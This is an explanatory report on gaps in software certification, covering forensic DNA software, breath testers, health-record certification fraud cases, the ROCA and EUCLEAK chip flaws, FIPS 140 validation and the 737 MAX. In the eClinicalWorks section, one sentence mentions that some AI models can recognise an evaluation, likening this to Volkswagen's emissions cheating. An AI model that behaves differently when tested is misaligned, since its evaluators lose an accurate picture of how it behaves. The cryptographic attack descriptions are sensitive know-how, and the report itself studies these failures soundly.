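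The judge admitted the STRmix results after twelve days of hearings. Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, observed that the defense's computer scientists had called a comprehensive review essential but that none had completed one. This is a reasonable criticism of their evidence, although Lerer complained that the defense's access to the code had been limited. The hearing also exposed a problem outside the software, which validating the program would not have revealed. The laboratory had excluded a person from one sample by eye, but when a defense lawyer re-ran the sample with that person, STRmix gave a ratio of 9,730 in favor of including them. This was below the laboratory's threshold for reporting, and the laboratory had since changed its rule on exclusions.

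Independent verification is hard to fund. Matthews and colleagues point out that laboratories buy the software while defendants are harmed by its errors, and a defendant who reports a fault may simply look guilty. They suggest routinely comparing the results of different programs, which requires no access to source code and is how the EuroForMix fault was found. Such comparisons would not catch every problem. Forensic's *Security Flaw Left Popular DNA Software Vulnerable to Hacking for 30 Years* reported in August 2026 that outside researchers had found a flaw, probably dating from 1995, that allowed undetectable changes to the data files most American laboratories read. Nobody is known to have exploited it.

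### Breath-alcohol testers

Code review has found faults in breath testers. New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a review of the source code of Draeger's Alcotest 7110 before ruling on the device in *State v. Chun* (2008). The review found a programming error that could produce a wrong result when a driver gave three breath samples instead of the usual two. The court ordered the state to have the error corrected and allowed the device's results as evidence, subject to conditions.

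In Massachusetts, the state's Office of Alcohol Testing withheld hundreds of records of failed calibrations from defense lawyers who were challenging a later Alcotest model. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the state's highest court excluded breath results from June 2011 to April 2019, which affected some 27,000 defendants. Reading the source code could not have revealed those failures, because they concerned individual devices and the office that maintained them.

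### Publishing anomalies instead of passes

NIST tests digital forensics tools, such as programs that copy a suspect's hard drive or extract messages from a phone, but doesn't certify them. Its Computer Forensics Tool Testing program prepares drives and devices with known contents, runs a specific version of a tool on them, and publishes the results, including any anomalies. In an early test on one version of Linux, the common copying program dd missed the last sector of drives with an odd number of sectors.

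An investigator can act on that information by, for example, checking the sector count or using another tool. A certificate would have hidden the problem if dd had passed, and might have discouraged people from using an otherwise good program if it had failed. But somebody in each laboratory has to read the reports and decide what matters. The method also suits disk copying better than DNA mixtures, because NIST knows exactly what the copy should contain, whereas nobody can state the correct likelihood ratio for most mixtures.

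### Staying on an old version

Each laboratory must validate STRmix for itself before using it on cases, so updating the program means more testing. The NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner's *STRmix v 2.7 Probabilistic Genotyping Software Operating Instructions* (2026) took effect on May 4, 2026, when the current version was 2.13, released the previous fall. Even version 2.10 dated from December 2022, according to *STRmix™ v2.10 Adds New Features to Groundbreaking Forensic Software* (2022).

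The time and expense of revalidation are a likely reason, though the laboratory hasn't given one in its instructions. When it adopted a new DNA testing kit earlier, it bought STRmix rather than spend the time and money to revalidate FST for that kit. The 2026 instructions include settings for a profiling kit labeled 2026, so the laboratory has apparently kept adapting version 2.7 to its equipment.

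The laboratory may have lost little by staying on version 2.7. Many of the new features in 2.13 are conveniences, such as preparing several reports at once, according to STRmix. Two of the published faults affected version 2.7.0, but the laboratory may be running a later 2.7 release. One occurs in extremely long calculations and can lead to a ratio that excludes a real contributor, though it is rare and usually produces an error message. The makers had corrected it in the 2.3 series, then accidentally undid the correction while making the code more efficient. The other affects only a function for cases in which the number of contributors is uncertain, and New York's analysts are instructed to leave the contributor range switched off. Staying on 2.7 also avoided a fault that appeared only in version 2.10.

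## Electronic health records

The US government made certification of medical records software valuable by paying doctors and hospitals to use certified products. In 2009 Congress created a program to move medicine from paper to electronic records, using what the law firm Ropes & Gray (2017) calls "financial carrots and sticks." Certification is officially voluntary for software makers, but few could afford to go without it. Certified products support care at more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of doctors' offices, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

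The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, sets the certification criteria. Most describe a function, such as keeping a log of who changed a record or sending data to another system. The maker attests that its product meets the criteria and pays an accredited private body to test it. ONC publishes the test procedures in advance, which is fair to makers and helps different testers reach the same result, but also shows a dishonest maker exactly what to fake.

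The subsidies also give the government a legal remedy when software passes certification that it should have failed. A doctor who claims federal money for using that software has made a false claim, even if the doctor did not know about the problem. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover the money, and more, from whoever caused the claim. It would have no such case if doctors had bought the software without federal help.

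### The sixteen drug codes

eClinicalWorks, one of the country's largest vendors of health records software, became the best-known defendant. The criteria required software to use standardized drug codes, and a finished product should be able to retrieve any code from a complete database. The certification test needed only 16. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the government alleged that the company typed those 16 codes directly into its software instead of building the general function, and passed.

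A tester could easily catch this trick by picking codes at random. Suppose, for illustration, that the full database has 10,000 codes and a program contains only the 16 on the published test. The program gets a perfect score on that test, but it would fail a test of one randomly chosen code 99.84% of the time. Random picks are much worse at finding unintentional gaps. A program missing 1% of the codes would still pass a random test of 16 codes about 85% of the time (0.99^16 ≈ 0.85).

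The government's other allegations would have been harder to test. It alleged that the software did not accurately log what users did, and that "in certain situations" it failed to record orders for scans reliably or to check for dangerous drug interactions. A tester following a short script may never produce those situations. The government also alleged that the software did not meet the requirement to let doctors move patients' data to another vendor's system.

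According to the government, eClinicalWorks concealed all this from its certifier, so the case is not evidence that the certifier was captured. A tester with no stake in the result would also have passed the software by following the same script. The standard required the whole function but the script tested only part of it, so the gap was not in the standard itself, where such failures normally originate.

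Stanley Nachimson, a health technology consultant quoted in RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, compared the case to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The motives were similar, but Volkswagen's method was more sophisticated. Its software detected when a car was being tested, much as some AI models can recognize an evaluation, and reduced emissions only then. eClinicalWorks did not need to detect testing because the test was public and always the same.

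### How it came out, and what it cost

The case began when Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for one of the vendor's customers, a New York City health agency, sued under the False Claims Act. The Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The government then took over the lawsuit. Delaney received about $30 million, far more than any test laboratory could expect for finding faults.

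The parties settled in May 2017 for $155 million. The company and three of its founders, including the chief executive, were jointly liable for $154.92 million. A developer paid $50,000, and two project managers paid $15,000 each. The settlement also resolved allegations that the company had paid customers kickbacks for promoting its product, so the total doesn't measure the cost of the false certification alone.

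No court found the company liable. eClinicalWorks had discontinued the customer referral program at issue in the kickback claims, but said it did not believe the program was unlawful. Girish Navani, the chief executive, said the settlement recognized that the company had "addressed the issues raised", according to Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*.

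The company also accepted five years of supervision that went well beyond certification. It had to hire an outside organization to assess its software quality controls and report every six months to the company and the health department's inspector general. The company still paid this assessor, but the inspector general received the reports directly and could act on them. The company also had to warn customers promptly of safety problems, keep a full list of those problems on its customer website, supply updated versions free and let customers move their data to a competitor without penalty.

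The case also became part of an argument over how much certification should cover. Some people wanted ONC to drop criteria for functions the subsidy program didn't use. Docnotes (2017), a health technology blog, disagreed and cited eClinicalWorks as a "great example" of why. The case can also reasonably be read as support for the other side, since a longer list of criteria would not have helped if a maker could cheat on each one.

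### Greenway and NextGen

eClinicalWorks was not the only vendor accused of this. In February 2019 Greenway Health agreed to pay $57.25 million. The Justice Department alleged that it had modified the software it used in the test run, so that the certifier would believe the product could handle the required clinical vocabulary. In July 2023 NextGen Healthcare agreed to pay $31 million over allegations that it had passed with the help of an auxiliary program designed only to perform the test scripts. The government said this concealed that the main product lacked required functions, such as recording certain vital signs. Two health workers at a South Carolina state agency that used the software had brought the case. These settlements, too, covered alleged kickbacks and involved no finding of liability. Three cases are too few to estimate how common cheating was, but they do show that the weakness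 was in the scheme and not just in one company or one set of drug codes.

### Usability reports

Software can have every required function and still be dangerous if its screens lead a doctor to order the wrong dose. Certification therefore required vendors to describe how they had designed certain risky functions around users' needs, to test those functions with users, and to publish the results.

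For *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards*, Ratwani, Benda and colleagues (2015) read the reports of 41 large vendors whose products had been certified. Fourteen vendors (34%) had not stated their design process, although the certification rules required it. Twenty-six (63%) had used fewer than the recommended minimum of 15 test participants, and only nine had tested with at least 15 people who had clinical backgrounds.

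The study, published in *JAMA*, assessed only the vendors' reports. A vendor with a sloppy report may have had a well-designed product, and the reports could not show whether patients came to harm. But a missing design statement is about the easiest deficiency for a certifier to find, far easier than a fault in millions of lines of code, and certifiers still passed vendors that had left out this required item.

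### Simulated prescriptions

Testing certified software in the hospitals that use it is a better way to find out whether it protects patients. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, used ten years of results from a test run by the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospitals. Someone at the hospital enters fictional patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, into the hospital's own records system. A clinician then orders drugs for them, including some dangerous orders, almost all of which come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The score is the share of dangerous orders that the system correctly warns about or blocks.

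A system could get a perfect score by warning about every order, so the test includes harmless orders. A hospital is disqualified if its system gives too many warnings on those orders or if it takes more than six hours to complete the test. Fewer than 1% of hospitals are disqualified each year.

| Type of dangerous order | Average score, 2009 | Average score, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 53.9% | 65.6% |
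| Basic checks, such as allergies and single doses | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as the patient's age or laboratory results | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug is unsafe given the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

After nearly a decade of subsidies, the average hospital's system still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. It had become almost perfect at the simplest check, which compares the drug with a list of the patient's allergies, but remained poor at checks that combine several facts about a patient.

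The sample was large, with 2,314 hospitals and 8,657 yearly results, but hospitals volunteered for the test. Classen and colleagues think the volunteers probably cared more about safety than most, so results nationwide may have been worse. The number of participating hospitals rose from 157 in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018, so the two averages describe largely different hospitals. If a hospital took the test twice in a year, the researchers kept the better score. Hospital staff recorded the results themselves, and the test's content changed only twice in ten years, so some of the improvement could have come from familiarity with the test.

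The study can't show what certification contributed. The government's certification rules were not yet in place in 2009, and the study did not compare certified products with uncertified ones. The rise of about 12 points could be due to certification, to the subsidies, or to hospitals gradually improving their systems.

The study does show how much the result depended on the hospital. Average scores ranged from 53.4% for the worst vendor to 67.4% for the best, but the choice of vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation in scores. Adding hospital characteristics such as size, location and ownership raised this to 14.6%. Each of the nine leading vendors had at least one customer with a perfect score. Hospitals often buy their drug safety tools separately from the records system, and they have great freedom in how they set both up. The system used to treat patients can therefore differ from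 the vendor's product that a laboratory tests.

Software that misses a third of dangerous orders can still be much safer than paper, which flags none of them. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a review of studies published by September 2013, pooled six studies that measured actual harm to patients. Electronic ordering was associated with about half as many preventable drug injuries as paper (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Most of the studies in the review compared a hospital before and after it switched, so other improvements made at the same time may account for part of the difference.

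### Checks after certification

After a product passes, certifiers must also look into complaints about it, and they can withdraw its certificate if it does not conform. In April 2013 the government announced that two EHRMagic products had lost their certificates. The company's certifier had received reports that the products lacked required functions, and a retest confirmed the reports.

Complaints are a weak way to find faults, because a doctor has to notice the problem and recognize that it breaks a certification requirement. A 2015 rule required certifiers to also check a random 2% of certificates each year by inspecting the software where it was in use. ONC stopped enforcing that requirement in 2017 and made random checks optional in 2020. Random checks might well have caught a program that included only 16 drug codes, since a working clinic would soon prescribe a drug that wasn't among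 them.

ONC had meanwhile begun to require developers to plan and report their own tests of products in actual use. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, reports that ONC's HTI-5 final rule, released on October 26, 2026, ends the formal annual plans and narrows what developers must report. ONC had also proposed to delete the usability requirement, as Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* explained to developers. The final rule keeps the requirement but replaces formal usability testing with attestation, so part of the certificate in effect becomes a supplier's declaration. Given what Ratwani and colleagues found in the old reports, this change may matter less than it seems to.

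### Disclosure of predictive algorithms

The same rule removes the part of the scheme that came closest to certifying AI. Records software often includes tools that predict, for example, which patients are developing sepsis or are likely to return to the hospital. ONC (2024) created criteria for such tools in a rule published in January 2024. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies one with certified software has had to give users 31 facts about it, which people in the industry call a "model card". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these facts cover who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and known limits, the data behind it, how well it performs, and how the developer validated it and will maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks, and certifiers could audit how they watched for declining performance.

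The rule set no minimum accuracy, so a product with a mediocre sepsis alert could be certified as long as its developer disclosed the alert's performance. NIST similarly publishes the anomalies in forensic tools instead of passing or failing them. Under the rule, however, the information comes from the developer, and it is much easier for a certifier to check that the information was provided than that it is true.

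In December 2025, less than a year after the duty began, ONC proposed to abolish it. The proposal would have removed 34 of the program's 60 criteria and revised seven. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged, but still abolishes the model card and risk management requirements. The rule's main effective date is December 28, 2026, according to GAO's November 16 review, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

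ONC argues that busy clinicians rarely looked at the cards, that the benefits did not justify the cost, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The department estimates savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, said it was still studying the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

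Most commenters on the model cards wanted to keep them. Some pointed out that the main readers were always the hospital committees that choose software and monitor its safety, rather than doctors at the bedside. This argument seems stronger to me, though neither side had much evidence after so short a trial. Doctors don't read the validation study for a blood test while seeing a patient either, but someone at the hospital still should. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the discrimination rule to cover them.

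ONC accepted a very similar argument about security. It had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but gave up after most commenters objected. Health care providers feared that they would have to verify those features themselves. Gayed notes that small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to get such features into a contract. The same providers will now have to bargain for facts about algorithms. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to put the 31 items into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital system can probably insist on these terms, but a rural clinic probably can't.

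## Security chips and cryptographic modules

The security chips in passports, bank cards and login keys face a much harder certification test than medical records software, whose test followed a short public script. Specialist laboratories look for ways to extract a chip's secrets. They still missed two serious flaws in chips from the German maker Infineon, and apparently missed one of them in dozens of examinations.

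### Common Criteria and FIPS 140

Common Criteria certificates cover products from smartcards to operating systems. The maker first writes a security target, which states what is to be evaluated and which security requirements it must meet. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the maker then assembles evidence that the product meets the target. A private laboratory checks the evidence, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A national body, such as Germany's BSI, issues the certificate.

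Each certificate usually has an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level means closer scrutiny, not more security features. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that an evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also shows how much an evaluation depends on its target. The evaluation of one network camera assumed that attackers could not connect anything malicious to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network connection. The certifier BSI (2018) stated on its certificate for an Infineon chip that the certificate was not an endorsement and gave no warranty.

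Under FIPS 140, the scheme for encryption modules, the government rather than the maker sets the requirements. NIST regards encryption by an unvalidated module as no protection, so a federal agency needs a module that has a certificate.

### ROCA

The ROCA flaw, disclosed in 2017, affected RSA keys generated by chips certified under both schemes. To make an RSA key, a chip picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, N. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can forge the owner's signature or read the owner's messages.

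Finding large primes is slow on a smartcard, because the chip has to try one random number after another. Infineon used a shortcut called "Fast Prime". Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out that every prime it produced had the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a known number, the product of the first several dozen primes (2 × 3 × 5 and so on), and only k and a are random. M is nearly as large as p, which leaves little room for k. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits, but k supplies only 37 random bits and a supplies only 62. The chip could therefore generate only about 2^99 different primes, instead of a number close to 2^256.

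That is still far too many to try one by one. But a method from 1996 can recover a prime from about half of its bits, and each guess at *a* gives the attacker more than half. The researchers replaced *M* with a smaller number that divides it, which left few enough values of *a* to try them all. The attacker needed only the public key, and *Public disclosure*, from CRoCS, the university laboratory behind the work, put the cost of breaking a key at no more than $76 for 1024 bits and about $40,000 for 2048 bits, a common length.

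The shortcut also left a pattern that anybody could look for. When successive powers of 65537 are divided by 11, the remainders alternate between 10 and 1. Every prime from the shortcut therefore leaves 1 or 10 when divided by 11, and so does every public key N made from those primes. An ordinary key can leave anything from 1 to 10, so the chance that ten ordinary keys would all leave 1 or 10 is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Checking a key against the patterns for all the primes in M shows whether it is affected in microseconds.

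Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* replied that BSI had certified the function and that nobody had discovered a mathematical weakness during certification. It credited the researchers with "advanced mathematical methods". That description is fair for the factoring, but much less so for the discovery of the missing randomness. The researchers first noticed the problem in the statistics of keys they had exported from cards, without seeing the source code or taking a chip apart. Published RSA standards all call for highly random primes, so the evaluators missed a defect they should have checked for.

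Secrecy may have contributed. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the library for certification only as compiled files, without source code. Thomas Roche, who found the later flaw, writes that laboratories do see the source code during evaluations, so the compiled files may have been only what customers received. Either way, outsiders could not read the code. Nemec and colleagues object that the scheme gives a product extra credit if its design is hard for attackers to obtain. Secrecy may deter some attackers, but it also delays honest researchers, and the flawed library had been in use since 2012 at the latest.

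### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to log in and sign documents for close to 5,000 public and private services. About 800,000 cards had the flaw, in a country of 1.3 million people.

The product certificates did little to warn them. In June 2017, an Austrian company sent a notice through the EU's incident system that named two certified products and the firm that had built them, but not Infineon. Estonia's cards had a separate certificate and used a different Infineon chip with the same library. Janovsky and colleagues later searched for certificates that referred to the chips behind the two Austrian products and found more than a hundred, but not Estonia's. A search could find Estonia's certificate only if an expert realized that the products shared the library.

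Estonia's government learned of the eID vulnerability around the start of September, shortly before local elections with online voting. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) concludes that vendors and international notification systems failed the country, and that it was able to act because of the researchers' information.

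On November 3, the police suspended the digital certificates on 760,000 cards. (These are files that link a person to a key, unrelated to product certification.) Cardholders could install a repair from a home computer, and around 330,000 cards had it a month later, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). The authority reported in *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* that it knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw. Estonia recovered quickly because it had built a way to update cards remotely and the cards already contained other encryption software.

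### EUCLEAK

Roche (2024) showed in *EUCLEAK* that someone who borrowed a YubiKey 5, a popular USB key for logging in, could copy its secret after recording the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes. Roche works for NinjaLab, a French firm that tests chip security.

The chip signs messages with a method called ECDSA. For each signature it picks a new secret number k and calculates

s = (h + r × d) / k

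Here h is a digest of the message, r is a public number derived from k, and d is the private key. The arithmetic is modular, meaning that it wraps around at a fixed number, like a clock. Anyone who learns k for one signature can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

d = (s × k − h) / r

As a toy example, suppose numbers wrap around at 101, with h = 20, r = 5 and s = 2. An attacker who learns that k = 2 calculates 2 × 2 − 20 = −16, which wraps around to 85, and divides 85 by 5 to get the private key, 17.

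The weak point was the division by k. Infineon's chip did it with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose timing depends on the numbers involved. An attacker can read the timing from the chip's emissions and work back to the number. Infineon had anticipated this kind of attack, so the chip first multiplied k by a random mask. But the mask had only 32 bits, as Roche explained in a later talk, so a computer could search all of its roughly 4.3 billion values. Infineon fixed this by making the mask as long as the numbers in the signature, which is 256 bits on a YubiKey.

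The attack is much harder to carry out than ROCA. The attacker has to open the device, needs about €10,000 of equipment, and may need the victim's password. Roche advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, since going without one is riskier.

Roche estimates that the flaw survived for 14 years and about 80 evaluations, all at the top two of the five grades for vulnerability analysis. He counts 77 certificates, plus 27 smaller reviews of changes. The number of fresh attempts was smaller, because many evaluations were repeats on the same few chip families, and Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually does the repeats. Roche carried out the full attack on only two products and found strong signs of the flaw in two others. He infers the flaw in the remaining products from the shared library, which Infineon neither confirmed nor denied. Missing the flaw in even a much smaller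 number of expert evaluations would be a poor record.

The best excuse for the evaluators is that nobody had published an attack on this form of the algorithm. A 2020 paper noted that another encryption library used this form as a protection against such attacks, and that specialists considered it safe. Evaluators who worked through the known attacks would have had no reason to look closely at it. However, Roche saw the uneven timing early in his own work and was surprised to find it in such a sensitive operation. He then took two years to turn it into an attack, with long breaks and one decision to give up. A laboratory with a fixed budget and a client waiting would find it hard to do the same.

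Roche told Infineon about the vulnerability in April 2024, and by late July the company had a working patch. Infineon offered him a patched chip to check, but he declined because he could not verify the repair without the source code, and he left that to the evaluation laboratories. BSI announced that German identity cards were not vulnerable. Some other products BSI had certified apparently were vulnerable and needed recertification with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new version in May 2024, but owners of older keys cannot update them.

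### Matching certificates to known flaws

Two famous flaws are weak evidence about certified products in general. Janovsky and colleagues, two of whom had helped to discover ROCA, wrote software that collects the public documents behind 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. The software compares each product's maker, name and version with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. In a hand check of 100 matched certificates, 89% of the matches were correct.

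The software found at least one known flaw for 88 active and 274 archived certificates, about 7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database. About 53% of those 684 had a known flaw, but that figure probably overstates the share for all certificates, since products often enter the database because somebody has found a flaw in them.

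About 59% of the flaws became public after the product was certified, so certification probably missed many of them. The other 41% were public beforehand, and the data can't show whether the makers had fixed them before certification. The most common types, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, are also common in open-source software.

The researchers also tested whether higher assurance levels went with fewer or milder flaws. In the table, −1 would mean that stricter requirements always went with fewer or milder flaws, and 0 would mean no relationship.

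| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Maker's procedures for fixing flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products that were evaluated more strictly had somewhat milder flaws, but hardly fewer of them. Janovsky and colleagues call the link with severity strong, though correlations of this size seem modest. The link is still some of the best evidence that closer scrutiny does some good. The positive figures in the last row may only mean that makers with good procedures report more of their flaws.

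The correlations don't account for differences between types of product, even though a firewall has more ways to fail than a simple device. They also leave out smartcards, the chips that get the most demanding evaluations, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. The software found only two distinct flaws in smartcards, ROCA and one in chips from another maker, NXP.

### Validated or repaired

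Because a FIPS 140 certificate covers only specific versions of a module, a repaired version has no certificate until the laboratory and the government have dealt with it. Until then, an agency can keep the validated module with the flaw or install the repaired one and lose its validation. (Georgia had no such excuse for leaving its voting machines unpatched, since the repaired version was already certified.)

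Modules can wait months for review. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, updated on November 30, 2026, the laboratory pays a fee and the file then waits until a reviewer is available. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one module, for Fortinet's wireless access points, spent at least 348 days on the list from May 2025. It waited 183 days for review and spent another 111 in "coordination". The rest went on rounds of comments, in which the laboratory had the file for 18 days and the government for 36. These figures cover only one module, so they don't establish an average, and they exclude its earlier time at the laboratory. In June 2026, laboratories had 233 modules under test, including one listed since August 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026).

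Vendors and users have some ways around the problem. For modules validated under the older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, NIST kept accepting certain changes that did not extend the certificate's life. People with ROCA-affected chips could generate their keys on another computer and load them onto the chip, which avoided the flaw without altering the certified software.

Common Criteria has a quicker route for minor changes, called a maintenance update. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates to products in which a flaw had come to light after certification. One apparently left the vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions so that users would keep it switched off. Another came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. In several, the makers argued that the flaws were outside the security target, but gave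 their reasons only in a confidential report. The quicker route is useful only if makers use it to repair the product, and in these cases they either used it late or used it to explain why no repair was needed.

Certificates can also lose their active status on a set date. NIST planned to move all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its "Historical" list on September 21, 2026, in favor of the newer FIPS 140-3. Before that date, Allison explained in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that the modules would keep running but that agencies should not include them in new purchases. Gervis (2025), in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*, warned vendors that they would no longer be able to use the old certificates to support new federal sales. Both work for companies that stood to gain from customers' urgency. There is still little public evidence of how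 many products lost their active status that day, or whether agencies delayed purchases as a result.

### Encryption in voting machines

The retirement also affected voting machines. The 2021 guidelines, which rely on FIPS 140 for encryption, require a module with "current" validation. In June 2026 the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) decided that only modules with "Active" status count as current. This excludes "Historical" modules, whose validation is more than five years old, and "Revoked" modules, whose validation is no longer valid.

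The Commission acknowledged that a module with historical status isn't necessarily unsafe, but its safety is less certain because nobody has checked it against the latest guidance. Active status doesn't prove that a module is safe, since the ROCA flaw was in FIPS-validated devices for years before anyone reported it. A voting machine can therefore be certified despite flaws that the encryption laboratory missed.

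It is also bound by the other scheme's deadlines. A module that is active when a maker starts designing a machine may become historical before the machine is ready. Until January 1, 2027, makers in that position can ask the Commission for case-by-case approval. After that, a maker may have to replace encryption even though nobody has found a fault in it. If NIST has not yet validated the replacement, the Commission cannot certify the machine until it does.

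## Aircraft software and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners are the best evidence that certification can work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from NASA and ten aviation authorities, reports that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. The reviewers thought certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had played a major role in this safety record. But the FAA had asked for the review because two nearly new 737 MAX airliners had crashed, killing 346 people, after certified software pushed their noses down.

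### How DO-178C works

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the usual standard for airliner software. The maker first works out how a software failure would affect the aircraft, which determines how much evidence the maker must produce. The standard does not tell engineers what the software should do.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | Every condition in every decision |
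| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount |
| E | None | The standard asks for nothing |

Engineers break down the requirements for each aircraft system into software requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. They keep records that link each requirement to its code and its tests. A reviewer can also trace a piece of code back to its requirement, which helps expose code that shouldn't be there, like the terminal program on Georgia's voting machines.

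Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests ran. If the tests didn't run some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code is unnecessary.

Suppose a function should act only when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. At level A, testers must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes four tests.

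| Flaps up | Autopilot off | Nose too high | Should the function act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

At level B, the first two tests would be enough, since they produce both outcomes. If the programmer had forgotten the autopilot condition, the code would pass both and fail the third. But it could pass all four even if the sensor that reports a high nose were broken.

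### How much credit the standard deserves

No fatal airline accident is publicly known to have happened because certified software failed to meet its requirements, but there have been close calls. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched up sharply near Perth because a latent software error let it use data from an accelerometer that had failed years before. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice dived without warning, injuring more than 100 people. One of its data units had sent false spikes, and the method for filtering spikes could not handle their timing because of a flaw in its design, not its coding.

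Researchers disagree about how much of this record is due to the standard. Nearly all airliner software goes through a similar process, so there is no comparison group. Backup systems and trained pilots can also keep a software fault from becoming an accident. The National Research Council committee credited the industry's safety culture, and the computer scientist John Rushby has pointed out that the industry also has long experience and is cautious about new designs.

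British evaluators ran automated analysis on the certified software of a military transport, the C-130J, and found no discernible difference in fault rates between level A and level B code. This was only one aircraft, certified under the previous version of the standard, but the result suggests that the extra testing at level A may add less than its cost implies. Aircraft software still has a much better record than the other industries covered so far, and such a thorough certification process probably contributed something to it.

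### What MCAS did

The FAA certified the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner from 1967, in March 2017. Its engines were larger than its predecessor's and sat in a different place, which changed how it handled. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). If the airplane's angle to the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail, to push the nose down. The airplane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

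On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times before the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 set off MCAS four times in six minutes, and 157 people died in the crash. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later. In its review of the redesigned airplane, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

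On both flights, MCAS responded to the false reading as its detailed specification required. But that specification did not meet Boeing's own broader design requirements, which said that MCAS should not interfere with recovery from a dive or have any "objectionable interaction" with the pilots' flying. Tests that compared the code with the detailed specification could not reveal this problem.

### How the change passed through certification

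*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) contains the fullest chronology, based on an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and calls the result "catastrophic" |
| June 2013 | Boeing staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid a "greater certification and training impact" |
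| December 2015 | A Boeing employee who acts for the FAA asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor |
| March 30, 2016 | Boeing managers approve a stronger MCAS. Hours later, the FAA agrees to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, without knowing about the change |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, Boeing engineers raise concerns about false readings and repeated activation, which colleagues dismiss |
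| March 8, 2017 | The FAA certifies the airplane |

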